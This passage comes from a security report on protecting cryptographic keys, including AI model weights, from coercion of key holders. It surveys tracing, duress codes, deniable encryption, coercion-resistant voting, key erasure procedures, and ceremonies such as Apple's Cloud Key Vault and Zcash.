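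Boneh and colleagues adapt this approach to threshold decryption. If at least *t* holders build a decoder, the investigator can trace it to at least one of them without seeing its internal workings. If fewer than *t* build it, the decoder also needs decryption shares from other holders. The investigator can still trace it if it works whenever it receives enough shares. If it accepts only one exact number of extra shares, the investigator cannot trace it and can at best confirm a suspicion about a particular group.

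Tracing has two limits. First, somebody has to obtain the decoder. Boneh and colleagues assume that a whistleblower provides it, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to let one leak. Second, the holders can avoid making a decoder by decrypting messages on request and shutting down when they receive a suspicious one. Boneh and colleagues think that buyers may dislike such a service, because the holders selling it see each message first and can cut them off. A coercer who holds the key holders captive has much less reason to worry about this, so tracing is weakest against compelled use.

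The researchers want to deter people who sell their shares. In their main example, the holders help run a blockchain and stand to lose money if they are traced. Someone offered a bribe *b* compares it with the expected penalty *qF*, where *q* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine. Tracing raises *q* from nearly zero, and a sensible seller refuses if *qF* is greater than *b*. A coerced holder instead compares *qF* with the harm threatened to himself or his family, and no employer can ethically impose a penalty large enough to outweigh that harm.

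Tracing can put a coerced holder in more danger. It doesn't show whether he was forced to give up his share or sold it, so a holder who expects punishment has a reason to hide what happened. That delays the alarm and leaves the coercer free to approach other holders. Tracing also gives the coercer a new threat, which is to reveal the decoder if the holder stops helping.

Tracing is still useful if the company treats the result as a reason to check on someone. The company learns which shares to replace first and who may need protection, and it may discover that a coercer reached more people than the threat specification assumed. It should promise in advance not to punish a holder who reports coercion promptly, and should keep the tracing result confidential while it investigates. Bribed holders will try to abuse this promise by claiming that someone threatened them. Investigators can check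 such claims against travel records, messages and payments, and letting an occasional bribed holder escape punishment does less harm than discouraging frightened holders from reporting coercion.

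## Letting a coerced holder signal or feign compliance

If a holder can report coercion only after his captors release him, the company may hear of it too late to replace his share or stop a forced signature. Designers have therefore looked for ways to let him secretly raise an alarm in front of the coercer, or hand over something harmless that passes for the secret. Either way, he has to deceive someone who may know how the system works. Researchers on electronic voting have studied this problem closely, because a coercer may stand behind a person voting from home and tell him how to vote.

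### A definition from electronic voting

A voting system resists coercion if a voter can disobey the coercer and get the result he wants without the coercer being able to tell. Küsters and Truderung (2018) define this formally in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* and suggest that their definition may apply beyond voting.

The coercer gives the voter a complete set of instructions, *v*. The voter has his own goal, such as having his vote counted for candidate B. A *run* is one possible course of the election, and γ is the set of runs in which the voter reaches his goal. The set *r*(*v*, *c*, *e*) contains the runs that can happen when the voter follows *v*, the coercer does *c* and everyone else does *e*. The notation ρ ~ ρ′ means that the runs ρ and ρ′ look the same to the coercer.

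The system resists coercion if, for every *v*, the voter has a counter-strategy *v*′ that meets three conditions:

- The voter reaches his goal whatever anyone else does, so *r*(*v*′, *c*, *e*) ⊆ γ for every *c* and *e*.
- Evasion can pass for obedience. For every run ρ in *r*(*v*′, *c*, *e*), there is some behaviour *e*′ of the other people and some run ρ′ in *r*(*v*, *c*, *e*′) such that ρ ~ ρ′.
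- Obedience can pass for evasion, which is the same condition with *v* and *v*′ exchanged.

Küsters and Truderung apply the two conditions about appearances only to a chosen set of runs, α, which excludes very unlikely results. For example, if the coercer orders a vote for candidate A and nobody else votes for A, a count of zero will expose a disobedient voter under any system.

This definition considers only what is possible, so a coercer who is 99 per cent sure that the voter disobeyed still counts as uncertain. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) uses a related definition with probabilities. The counter-strategy must succeed almost every time, and the coercer's chance of guessing correctly whether the voter obeyed must stay below a bound, δ. A coercer could guess correctly half the time by tossing a coin, and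 may do slightly better even against an ideal voting system, because the published result reveals some information.

For a key holder, *v* might be to enter their PIN and decrypt the file, and *v*′ might be to enter a different PIN that alerts the security team. The goal γ would be that the team learns of the attack and the coercer doesn't get the file. Designers have to prepare a counter-strategy for every demand they expect, because a frightened holder can't be expected to invent one.

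### What the coercer can check

A coerced voter can hide disobedience fairly easily because the ballot is mixed with thousands of others, but a coercer who demands a decrypted file can open it and see whether he got what he wanted. If he demands a model's weights, he can run the model and compare its answers with those of the developer's public service, so he would soon detect a smaller decoy model.

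Fraser, Garms and Quaglia describe the same problem with bank transfers in *On the Incoercibility of Digital Signatures*. A victim forced to sign a transfer might secretly mark the signature as coerced, and the bank might then refuse to pay. But the coercer will notice that the money has not arrived, so the researchers consider their method unsuitable for this case.

The chance of deceiving a coercer therefore depends on what he has asked for.

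| Demand | How the coercer can check | Room for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt a file | He opens it | Very little |
| Sign a program | He verifies the signature, then sees whether the program runs | Little once the program should be running |
| Hand over one key share | He needs other shares or published checking values | Good if this is his first victim |
| Sabotage the system later | He waits for the effect | Good until the deadline |
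| Tell nobody | He watches for police or changed keys | Good if the company reacts discreetly |

A coercer who has no other shares can't tell a false key share from a true one, unless the dealer has published values for checking them. A company that wants its holders to be able to lie should therefore keep those values inside the machines that need them. Even then, a coercer with enough shares and a copy of the ciphertext can recombine the key, find that it doesn't work, and coerce the holders again.

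Public records can also help a coercer check whether his victim complied. Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso (2020) describe an attack on elections in which people can replace a coerced ballot by voting again. The coercer makes his victim vote an unusual number of times, then looks in the published data for someone who voted exactly that often. If he finds nobody, he knows that the victim voted again. Their voting system, VoteAgain, adds dummy ballots so that the data look the same whether or not the victim voted again. Where signatures are logged publicly, a coercer could similarly demand a signature on a distinctive file and check that it appears in the log, so a false signature would have to appear there just as a genuine one would.

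### Panic passwords

In 2008 Clark and Hengartner analysed *panic passwords*, which silently raise an alarm when entered. They assumed that the coercer knows how the scheme works. If each user has one normal password and one panic password, the coercer can demand both and pick one at random, which gives him an even chance of avoiding the alarm. If he can try both and notice a difference, he can tell which is which without guessing.

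"Panic Passwords: Authenticating under Duress" (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) proposes giving users more panic passwords than any coercer could ask for. In one of its schemes, the real password is a series of five dictionary words, and any other five words from the dictionary raise the alarm. An entry containing anything else counts as a typing mistake, so most typos don't raise the alarm.

The designers must also decide what the coercer gets after the alarm. The system can show him a decoy, which protects the secret until he checks it. It can also give him what he demanded, which will pass any check but protects the secret only if someone intervenes in time. Some systems erase the key instead, but that helps a coercer who wants it destroyed. Giving him what he demanded is much less dangerous with a split key, because one holder can produce a genuine decryption share while the alarm warns the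 others not to produce theirs.

Panic passwords are hard for a frightened person to use. Lueks and colleagues note that false-credential methods require people to lie convincingly and to remember or store a secret. The system also cannot tell a user whether he entered the right credential, because the coercer could read the message too. Lueks and colleagues prefer to let voters obey completely and vote again once the coercer has gone. A key holder could similarly approve the request and cancel it during a waiting period. This takes no acting, but he has to get free before the wait ends.

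False alarms are a further problem. Suppose the nine holders in the specimen specification each log in twice a week, for a total of 936 logins a year, and enter a panic password by mistake once in every thousand logins. The company will get about one false alarm a year, and it may go decades without a real one. The response has to be easy enough to repeat and discreet enough not to endanger a real captive. For example, the system could report a routine maintenance delay while a colleague checks on the holder through another channel.

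### A secret agreed before the coercer arrives

A holder would benefit from being able to signal duress without having arranged anything in advance. Loki, a voting protocol published in 2024, is an attempt at something similar. It is meant to protect a voter even when the coercer stays until the polls close, provided that the voter had a private moment at some point.

The voting scheme Loki keeps a public list of encrypted ballots for each voter, including dummy ballots that a trusted server adds. When a voter votes freely, he includes the list positions of all his earlier free ballots. Under coercion he gives a false set of positions, and the server secretly ignores the ballot. The voter and the server share no secret at the start, because the list is empty.

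Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer can often guess the positions. They modelled Estonia's 2021 local election, in which about 95 per cent of voters cast only one vote, leaving a coercer few possibilities to try. A coercer with time to submit three ballots would override the voter's choice at least 80.5 per cent of the time, and one with time for only one ballot would do so at least 26.8 per cent of the time. They also found that a coercer who orders a voter to abstain can sometimes confirm that the voter obeyed, because if the list ends up with a single ballot, that ballot must be a dummy.

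More generally, they prove that no repair can work without a secret agreed beforehand. The proof covers voting systems in which the last valid ballot counts and a signal marks each ballot as free or coerced. It assumes that the private moment can come at any time and that a voter has a real chance of voting at either of the first two opportunities. Without a prior secret, the system can't reliably tell the voter from the coercer. If a new signal can easily replace an old one, the coercer waits until the voter has voted and then overrides him. If it can't, the coercer votes first and the voter can't override the coercer's ballot.

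Their corrected version, CR-Loki, gives each voter a random credential during registration, when the coercer must be absent. The voter can later hand over any random number and claim it is his credential. The server also adds ballots to every voter's list at each clock tick, so the length of the list reveals nothing.

The theorem is about elections, but the reasoning also applies to a vault. A coercer who has a holder's card and PIN and knows the whole procedure can do everything the holder can do, unless the holder has a secret that the coercer does not know about or cannot identify. The company should therefore agree duress codes with each new holder in private before giving them any access. Changing a code should require a visit and a second person, or a coercer could make the holder replace it from home.

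The people who run the alarm then become targets too. CR-Loki is faster than a leading alternative partly because its server can read voters' credentials, so voters have to trust the server. Similarly, an administrator who can see which holders have used duress codes can tell a coercer which of them deceived him.

### Decoys and how many to prepare

*Deniable encryption*, which Canetti, Dwork, Naor and Ostrovsky introduced in 1997, lets someone explain a ciphertext as the encryption of a different message. The simplest illustration is a one-time pad, which adds a random key to the message. Modulo 17, the message 11 and the key 5 give the ciphertext 16. A coerced sender can claim that the message was 3 and the key 13, which also give 16. Every possible message has a matching key, so the coercer can't disprove this claim.

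Ordinary public-key encryption doesn't let a coerced sender lie about what a message said. It mixes a random number into each message, and a coercer who demands that number can encrypt the claimed message again and compare the result with the original ciphertext. A sender-deniable scheme lets the sender compute a false random number that makes a false message match the ciphertext. Chakraborti, Suciu and Sion (2022) object in *Wink* that the most advanced schemes depend on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for hiding how a program works, which they consider impractical. A one-time pad also lets the holder lie, but it is practical only for small secrets because the key has to be as long as the data. For model weights, the holder would need terabytes of key.

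*Hidden volumes* are much easier to use. A program such as VeraCrypt creates an encrypted container whose unused space is filled with random data. One password opens a set of harmless files, and another opens a second volume in what looks like the unused space. As long as the second volume looks random, a coercer with only the first password can't prove that it exists. But he may be able to if he has an earlier copy of the disk and sees that supposedly unused space has changed. Traces of the hidden files may also remain elsewhere on the computer.

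*Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (Ahmad, Rass and Seyedi, 2026) extends decoys from stored data to calculations. A user hides the inputs to several small calculations in the least significant bits of images and sends the images to a cloud service. The service applies the same logical operations to every position. The hidden bits determine what those operations compute, so a single pass carries out one real calculation and several decoys. Under coercion, the user reveals a decoy, and the coercer can check that its result is correct.

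By their analysis, a user who prepared *L* calculations, including the real one, can survive *t* revelations only while *t* is less than *L*. If he prepared ten, nine are decoys. After he has revealed seven decoys, three calculations remain, and a coercer who knows that there were ten has a one-in-three chance of picking the real one at random. After nine revelations, only the real one is left. Preparing more decoys is easy, but the user has to do it before anyone coerces him.

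Most hidden volumes do poorly by this standard. With one decoy and one real volume, *L* is 2, and the first revelation uses up the only decoy. Clark and Hengartner's dictionary scheme avoids this limit because the user can invent new panic passwords on the spot. That works when the password only has to raise an alarm, but not when it must reveal a decoy file or calculation, which has to exist already.

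A coercer who doesn't know *L* can still work out how much an image could hold. A small image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 usable bits, enough for 3,072 calculations of 16 bits each, so he may reasonably suspect that the user has more to reveal. Ahmad and colleagues show that he cannot prove it if the real data, decoys and filler all have the same statistical pattern. But real data often have a distinctive pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that a coercer's suspicion endangers the user even when the proof holds.

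### Signatures with a hidden warning

A coerced signature has to pass public verification, or the coercer will reject it. Some older schemes, such as *monotonic signatures*, fail for this reason. They let a signer change the verification procedure after someone has extracted part of the key. The coercer can then test his forged signature, see it fail and conclude that the signer changed the procedure.

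Fraser and colleagues solve this with *incoercible signatures*. Anyone can verify them, but only a trusted party, the *authenticator*, can tell which ones the signer made freely:

1. The authenticator publishes a key for deniable encryption.
2. The signer picks a secret string *s*, encrypts it to the authenticator and publishes the ciphertext as part of his own public key.
3. To sign freely, he hashes the message together with *s*, encrypts the hash to the authenticator and signs the message along with this ciphertext.
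4. Under coercion, he invents another string, *s*′, and uses it instead. Deniable encryption lets him produce false random numbers that make his published ciphertext appear to contain *s*′.
5. The authenticator decrypts both ciphertexts and sees that they do not match.

The coercer can demand the signing key and every random number the signer has used, then sign messages himself. His signatures will all verify publicly, but the authenticator will recognise them as false because he doesn't have *s*. The authenticator does not learn the signing key, so it cannot forge signatures.

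The coercer must be absent when the signer creates the keys. If the coercer chooses the random numbers used, he can generate the same keys himself, and the signer has no secret left. Fraser and colleagues prove that no scheme can prevent this unless the authenticator contributes a secret of its own. The result for voting is similar, since it also requires a private moment at the start.

They suggest using such signatures for endorsements within an organization. A member who is forced to recommend a colleague for a job can sign falsely, and the person making the appointment can quietly choose someone else and invent a reason. Excuses are harder to invent for code, because a coercer who has obtained a signature on a hostile program will want to know why the company's machines refuse to run it. A release process that often holds programs back for testing would give the holder a believable excuse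 for a few days.

The construction shares the practical problems of deniable encryption, on which it depends. A smart card may be simpler. If the card attaches an encrypted flag to every approval, marking it as free or coerced, and never releases the random numbers used in the encryption, the coercer cannot repeat the encryption to check the flag. Ordinary encryption is then enough, and the holders can still produce a standard threshold signature. The protection fails if the coercer can open the card or reach whoever decrypts the flags.

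### Keys that a holder cannot recite

Bojinov and colleagues tried to avoid the need to lie by giving people a secret they could use but not describe. In their experiment, first published in 2012, volunteers played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and they pressed the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. During 30 to 60 minutes of training, the game kept repeating one 30-item sequence, mixed with other items. The players later performed better on that sequence than on unfamiliar ones, although they could not recite it. The advantage was still measurable after two weeks.

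To log in, a user plays the game again with both trained and untrained sequences, and the system checks whether he does better on the trained ones. Each sequence contains every ordered pair of different keys exactly once, which allows 6⁴ × 24⁶ sequences, or about 248 billion. If a coercer made a captive play possible sequences nonstop for a year, at five minutes each, the captive would get through about 105,000 and have roughly one chance in 2.4 million of playing the right one. This assumes that the coercer can't speed up the search by testing short fragments.

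The method makes the secret hard to disclose, but a coercer can still take the holder to the login terminal and force him to use it by playing the login game. Bojinov and colleagues therefore assume that users log in at a guarded place where no coercer can accompany them. But a guard can't tell whether someone is holding the user's daughter hostage elsewhere. Someone who records the game might also work out the secret sequence, and a coercer can target the administrators of the system that stores it.

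The sequence also can't replace an encryption key. A computer testing a billion sequences a second could try them all in about four minutes, so the secret is useful only with a device that limits the number of attempts. The experiment shows that people can learn a secret without being able to tell it to anyone, but it didn't test whether they could still perform under threat. A terrified holder might fail to log in even if he wanted to cooperate.

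### A coercer who never believes it

The most serious objection to hidden secrets is that a coercer who knows about them may never believe he has been given the last one. A holder who has revealed everything looks just like one who is still hiding something, because coercion resistance by definition means that the coercer cannot tell obedience from evasion. The same property that keeps a coercer from confirming that a voter obeyed also keeps an obedient captive from proving that he has nothing left to reveal.

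Suppose the coercer thinks there is a probability *h* that the captive is still hiding the real secret. If the deception is perfect, nothing the captive hands over can change *h*. As in the earlier calculation of whether an attack is worthwhile, the coercer will continue as long as *hV* exceeds *C*, where *V* is the value of the secret and *C* is now the expected cost of continuing. Hidden volumes may therefore protect people who use them at the expense of those who don't.

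Chakraborti and colleagues reply that everyone should have the feature. Their system, Wink, hides messages in the random values that encrypted messaging apps already send. It runs in a protected area of a phone's processor and also performs the app's ordinary encryption, so manufacturers would have a reason to install it on every phone. Having Wink would then not be evidence that a person had used it to hide messages. This helps a known key holder much less than an ordinary phone owner, because the coercer chose the key holder for his job and already has a strong reason to think he has access to a secret.

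Their other reply is that torture would be useless, since only the manufacturer could extract information from the protected area. This assumes that the coercer is rational, knows how the phone works, and believes that the user cannot comply. The design also gives the coercer a reason to target the manufacturer.

Deceiving a coercer briefly may also be enough. Some of the wrench attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied failed because the victims handed over false credentials. A kidnapper worried about the police may leave with a plausible decoy, but a security service can hold its captives until it has checked what they handed over.

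A silent alarm that gives the coercer a genuine result is safer for the holder than a decoy. Suspecting a decoy gives the coercer a reason to keep hurting the holder, which keeps *h* high, while suspecting an alarm raises *C* and gives him a reason to leave, because help may already be on its way. He may still punish the holder or take him somewhere else, so the alarm needs to reach people who can act quickly and who know not to call the holder's phone.

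For the hypothetical developer with nine holders, this suggests a public policy that nobody keeps decoys or hidden layers. Each holder has one share and a duress code that produces a genuine approval while silently alerting the others. That approval has no effect alone, and the other holders can refuse to add theirs. A holder who is blackmailed for months will have many chances to ask for help privately, so a confidential phone line is more useful to him than a duress code if he trusts the company not to punish him for calling.

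## Erasing keys so that nobody can disclose them

Splitting a key and giving its holders duress codes makes coercion harder, but a coercer who reaches enough holders can still get the key. *Cryptographic erasure* destroys every copy of the key, so the data becomes unreadable and nobody can disclose the key. It typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the data, and it also works on ciphertext that a thief copied years ago. The owner loses the data too, unless he has another copy under a different key.

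### When to erase

*Routine erasure* happens on a schedule, before anyone makes a threat. A company might destroy the key to a retired model 30 days after replacing the model. The former key holders then have nothing to give a coercer, and they do not have to deceive him or do anything while he watches. If he knows the schedule and believes that the company follows it, he has little reason to approach them. Routine erasure therefore protects key holders best, but it works only for keys that nobody needs any more.

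*Triggered erasure* happens when a holder enters a duress code or when a dead-man switch detects a missed check-in. Until then, the key still exists and the coercer still has a reason to attack. If he finds out that the holder entered a duress code, he may retaliate. A missed check-in is harder to blame on the holder, but a coercer who knows about the deadline has a reason to use more violence sooner. He can also force the holder to check in on time, so the check-in needs its own duress code.

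Erasing a key is riskiest during an attack. A holder who erases it in front of a kidnapper removes the kidnapper's reason to keep him alive, and a holder who erases it when police arrive with a warrant may be committing a crime. If several strangers break in at night, he is unlikely to get the chance. Employers should not expect anyone to erase a key under these conditions, and any emergency erase button should be with colleagues whom the coercer is not holding.

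| Timing | Coercer's reason to attack | Effect on the holder | Main risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | None, if he believes the key is gone | Protects him if the coercer believes it | Needing the data later |
| Duress code | The key exists until someone enters the code | May provoke the coercer if he notices | Someone enters the code by mistake |
| Missed check-in | The key exists until the deadline | Leaves him less open to blame, but hurries the coercer | Illness, forgetfulness or an outage |
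| Button during the attack | The key exists until someone presses it | Most likely to provoke the coercer | Panic or sabotage |

These judgements rest on the coercer's incentives, not on recorded cases of key erasure. The closest evidence comes from the pharmacies' time-delay safes, but there the robbers knew in advance that staff could not open the safes on demand.

### Destroying every copy

The main American guidance on erasing data is NIST Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025). Its second revision replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, the revision expands the types of keys an owner can destroy to erase data and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the final text calls for cryptography of at least 128-bit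 strength.

Chandramouli and Hibbard's public draft of July 2025 sets out the conditions in detail. Adapted to a key that a coercer might want, they lead to this procedure:

1. **Check that encryption came first.** If anyone stored the data before turning encryption on, readable remnants may survive. Erasing the key is not enough in that case, or if nobody knows.
2. **List every copy of the key.** This includes backups, copies left with another company, and copies encrypted under a wrapping key.
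3. **Destroy each copy** with a method that suits the device it is on. If the data key exists only in wrapped form, destroying every copy of the wrapping key is enough.
4. **Verify the result.** Someone checks that each operation finished without errors, then decides whether the method was good enough for such a valuable key.
5. **Record it.** The certificate gives the device's serial number, the method and tool, and the name, position and signature of the person who checked the work.

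The list also has to include anything that someone could use to recreate the key. Distrust's system, for example, derives many keys from one root secret. Destroying one of them achieves nothing if the holders can still recover the root and derive it again. For a split key, the list includes the shares. Destroying four shares of a 4-of-7 split is enough in theory, but destroying all seven guards against an overlooked copy.

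Overwriting a file is an unreliable way to destroy a key on flash storage, because the drive also spreads data over spare cells that the user can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive that has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but makes only 900 available. Overwriting all 900 may leave an old copy of the key in the other 124. Overwriting again does not solve this, and they advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk up to 39 times. It is better to keep the key in a device that can erase its own key storage directly.

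Physical destruction can also fail. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding and pulverizing only for the least sensitive data, and warn that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable. A strong magnet is unlikely to erase a solid-state drive. If a team uses an ordinary laptop for a key ceremony, Distrust advises demagnetizing, shredding and burning it afterwards, including its memory chips, and scattering the debris across several disposal sites.

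A device may report success without having erased everything. The draft guidance includes a sample statement from an imaginary manufacturer whose drive may find a defect where it stores a key. The drive tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if the rest of the operation worked. Before relying on a device, a buyer should therefore ask how it handles such errors.

The certificate is useful evidence, but it covers only the devices that somebody remembered to list. It can also record where the backups are, which would help a coercer find any that survive. The company should destroy the backups before it files the certificate.

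### Changing only the wrapping key

A common mistake is to replace the wrapping key after a theft and leave the data key unchanged. Suppose a company encrypts its model weights with data key A and encrypts A with wrapping key 1. A foreign intelligence service steals the encrypted weights. When the company finds out, it encrypts A with a new wrapping key 2 and destroys wrapping key 1, which takes seconds because A is tiny.

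But A still decrypts the stolen file. A year later, the service coerces enough holders of wrapping key 2 into unwrapping A, and then it can read the weights it stole the year before. The company has to replace the data key as well:

1. Generate data key B inside the protected system.
2. Decrypt the weights with A and encrypt them again with B.
3. Encrypt B with wrapping key 2 and check that the new file opens correctly.
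4. Replace every stored copy of the old file, including backups.
5. Destroy A, every wrapped copy of A, and wrapping key 1.

If the system processes two gigabytes a second, re-encrypting a two-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. Finding and replacing the backups will probably take much longer. The weights are also briefly readable inside the machine during re-encryption, so the company has to guard it like any other decryption.

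| What the company does | What stays the same | Can coerced holders open the stolen file? |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshes the shares | Wrapping key and data key | Yes |
| Replaces the wrapping key | Data key | Yes |
| Replaces the data key but keeps a backup of the old one | Old data key | Yes, if they can reach the backup |
| Replaces the data key and destroys every copy of the old one | Only the weights themselves | No |

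After the full procedure, the stolen file stays unreadable even if every holder cooperates with the service. The holders can still decrypt the new file, but the service would have to steal terabytes again to get it, which gives the company another chance to catch the theft. The procedure does not protect the stolen file if the service has already obtained A.

An earlier copy of the key may also survive inside a self-encrypting drive, which encrypts everything from the day it leaves the factory. When the owner later sets a password, the drive may simply wrap the existing data key with it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to find out how the drive destroyed the earlier copy of that key.

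### Proving that a key is gone

NIST defines a destroyed key as one for which "no information about its value can be recovered." A company can rarely prove that it has met this standard. Someone can prove that he has a key by using it, but he has no comparable way to prove that he doesn't have one. For example, witnesses who watch a smart card burn can't tell whether anyone copied its key the year before.

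Small doubts about each copy add up. If a company kept a key in five places and outsiders are 99.5 per cent sure that it erased each copy, they should see a 2.5 per cent chance that at least one copy survives, assuming these judgements are independent. That is more than enough to tempt a coercer who values the secret at a hundred times his expected loss and thinks the holder could reach any surviving copy.

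It is easier to stop people copying a key than to prove later that they deleted every copy. A company can generate the key in front of witnesses, inside a device that never releases it, and then account for the few objects that control the key.

#### Apple's administrator cards

Apple took this approach with its Cloud Key Vault, which helps customers recover their saved passwords after losing all their devices. *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* (Krstić, 2016), Apple's Black Hat conference presentation, explains how it works. The customer's device encrypts a backup with a random key and sends Apple a protected copy of that key. Only an HSM can release the key, and only to someone who knows the customer's security code, which is often just the device's passcode.

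A short code is easy to guess, so the HSMs allow only ten failed attempts. They work in groups of five. Each HSM keeps its own count, and a majority must agree before an attempt can proceed, so an attacker does not get ten guesses at each of them. But anyone able to install new software on the HSMs could remove the limit. Installing software required a signature made with a set of administrator smart cards, which three organizations within Apple kept in separate safes, inside tamper-evident bags.

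Before putting the HSMs into service, members of all three organizations met in a secure facility. They compared the serial numbers on the bags and cards and attested that nobody had made other cards or opened the bags. Then they put the cards through a blender. Finally, they attested that all the cards were gone, that nobody had used them to sign other software the HSMs would accept, and that they knew of no other way to change the software.

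Apple destroyed only its own ability to change the vault's rules, so no customer lost any data. According to Lawfare, Apple's staff then had no administrative access to the vault. A kidnapper or a court could no longer force them to install software that allows unlimited guesses. For the same reason, they could not fix any flaw they found.

The evidence that the cards are gone is still mostly the word of Apple employees. All three organizations answered to the same chief executive, who could have ordered them to make another set before the ceremony. Destroying the cards also did not stop Apple from building a different vault. *Apple's Cloud Key Vault* (Schneier, 2016) relays an argument from the *Keys Under Doormats* researchers that giving the police access would require Apple to replace the HSM. A government could order such a replacement, although Apple would probably also have to change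 the software on customers' devices, because the devices are built to trust a particular set of HSMs. *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (Bellovin, 2016) accepts that Apple had valid business reasons for the vault but warns that keeping backup copies of keys is a serious risk.

Outside auditors can provide better evidence, but they may see only part of the system. When NCC Group (2018) assessed a similar vault at Google, its auditors visited one data centre and checked two cards. The firmware at the time required them to check every card in a group before they could vouch for it. Newer firmware lets an auditor check a whole group through one card, provided the auditor trusts the keys the devices use to sign statements about themselves.

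#### The Zcash ceremony

Private transactions in the cryptocurrency Zcash rely on mathematical proofs that need a set of public parameters. Creating the original parameters also produced a secret, which the developers called "toxic waste", that nobody was supposed to use again. Anyone who had it could have counterfeited coins without detection.

In October 2016, six people in different places created the parameters together, each contributing a secret piece and then destroying it. A counterfeiter would have needed all six pieces, so one honest participant was enough to make the ceremony safe. Requiring every piece is normally risky because losing one makes the secret unrecoverable, but here that was the aim. If each participant had an independent 5 per cent chance of giving a coercer their piece, the coercer would have had a one in 64 million chance of getting all six.

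The participants took elaborate precautions. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, did his part while driving across British Columbia and later burned his computer with a propane torch. Edward Snowden took part under a false name and revealed his involvement in 2022. No participant can prove that they didn't keep a copy of their piece, but a coercer who captured one would still have needed the other five. Each participant therefore had a believable reason for being unable to comply.

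In 2019 the company behind Zcash disclosed that the original ceremony had mistakenly published extra values that would have let someone counterfeit coins even after the secret was destroyed. The company had fixed the flaw in 2018 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In 2022 Zcash introduced a newer type of proof that needs no such ceremony, so there is no secret to destroy.

### Keys that expire by themselves

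A dead-man switch needs a timer, and whoever controls the machine running it can stop the timer or copy the key before time runs out. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues at the University of Washington presented Vanish in 2009. They designed it to avoid relying on any one machine and to protect old messages even if someone later obtained both the stored ciphertext and the user's passwords.

Vanish encrypted each message with a new key, split that key into shares and scattered them among the computers of Vuze, a file-sharing network with about a million participants. Those computers deleted stored values after about eight hours. Once too few shares remained to rebuild the key, nobody could read the message, not even its sender or recipient. The user did not have to delete anything, so a coercer who arrived the next day could not blame the user for destroying the key.

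Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues defeated Vanish in 2010. They joined the network under many false identities (a Sybil attack) and saved the values that other computers sent them before those values expired. They could recover the keys to more than 99 per cent of Vanish messages, at about a hundredth of the cost its designers had estimated. They concluded that public networks of this kind probably could not make Vanish secure.

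The attack only worked on messages sent while someone was collecting shares. A coercer who arrived after the deadline would have had to find someone who had archived them. But Vanish users couldn't tell whether anyone had, so they couldn't know whether their messages had really expired. Vanish relied on a million strangers' machines instead of one trusted machine, which made it easier for an attacker to join the system. A company is better off using a few known organizations and having each erase its share on schedule.

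#### False triggers

A dead-man switch is most likely to destroy a key by accident. Suppose a holder has to check in every day and innocently misses one check-in in a thousand. If a single missed check-in erases the key, the chance of losing it within a year is about 31 per cent. With seven such holders, any of whom can set off the switch, the chance is 92 per cent.

Requiring three of the seven to miss the same check-in reduces the chance to about one in 78,000, if their failures are independent. But one outage of the check-in service would make all seven fail together. If such an outage has a 1 per cent chance in a year, it is by far the larger risk.

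A false trigger can be very expensive. Suppose that losing the key would force the company to spend again the $78 million that RAND reports for training GPT-4, and that the switch lowers the annual chance of disclosure by one in a thousand.

| Rule | Annual chance of accidental loss | Expected loss per year | How costly disclosure must be to justify the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, one missed check-in | 31% | $24 million | $24 billion |
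| Three of seven, with a 1% chance of an outage | 1% | $780,000 | $780 million |
| Three of seven, with no outages | 0.0013% | $1,000 | $1 million |

A longer interval between check-ins reduces false triggers but gives a kidnapper more time. If he strikes just after a daily check-in, he has almost 24 hours before the next one, longer than the 16-hour torture in France.

A more sensible trigger destroys only the missing holder's share. In a 4-of-7 split, the other six holders can still use the key, and they can create a replacement share when he returns. The company must replace lost shares before four are gone, but one false alarm does little harm. A captive holder can no longer contribute his share, although the coercer may not believe him.

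#### Extortion by threatened destruction

Anyone who can trigger a key's erasure can demand money not to do so. If the key protects the owner's only copy of the data, the owner may pay almost as much as the data is worth. An extortionist may not need to break into the system. If three missed check-ins erase the key, he can detain three holders and demand payment before the deadline.

Keeping a second copy of the data under a different key that isn't erased automatically removes most of this leverage. But it gives a coercer who wants to read the data another set of holders to pursue. The company can reduce the danger by suspending the key immediately after a missed check-in but requiring several people to approve erasing it permanently. This protects against kidnappers who have only a day, but less well against a government that can hold people until they agree to lift the suspension.

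Automatically erasing a whole key therefore makes sense mainly when disclosure would be much worse than permanent loss. The group protecting the names of dissidents may decide that this is true for them. A company with a valuable model is usually better off limiting automatic erasure to individual shares and temporary copies, and destroying whole keys only after replacing them or retiring the data.

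### Keys designed to survive destruction

Zhang, Song and colleagues have the opposite aim in *There Is Always a Way Out! Destruction-Resistant Key Management*. They want an owner to be able to recover a key even after losing every device and server that stored it. They cite someone who lost access to 7,500 bitcoins when a hard drive failed, and the 2022 volcanic eruption in Tonga, which destroyed information infrastructure across most of the country.

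Their solution is to derive the key from things the owner knows, such as passwords, and from physical traits, such as fingerprints and irises. The owner also splits the key among several servers for easy access in normal times. If all the servers are destroyed, he can rebuild the key from some of these factors, even if he has forgotten a password or injured a finger.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the owner turns three personal factors into the secret numbers 2, 3 and 5, again using arithmetic modulo 17. He builds a polynomial that equals zero at each of these numbers:

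(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 5) = *x*³ − 10*x*² + 31*x* − 30

The key is the last term, −30, which is 4 modulo 17. The owner publishes the coefficient of *x*², which reveals that the three secrets add up to 10. If he later forgets the 5 but still has 2 and 3, he can subtract them from 10 to recover it and then calculate the key. With all three secrets, he doesn't need the published value.

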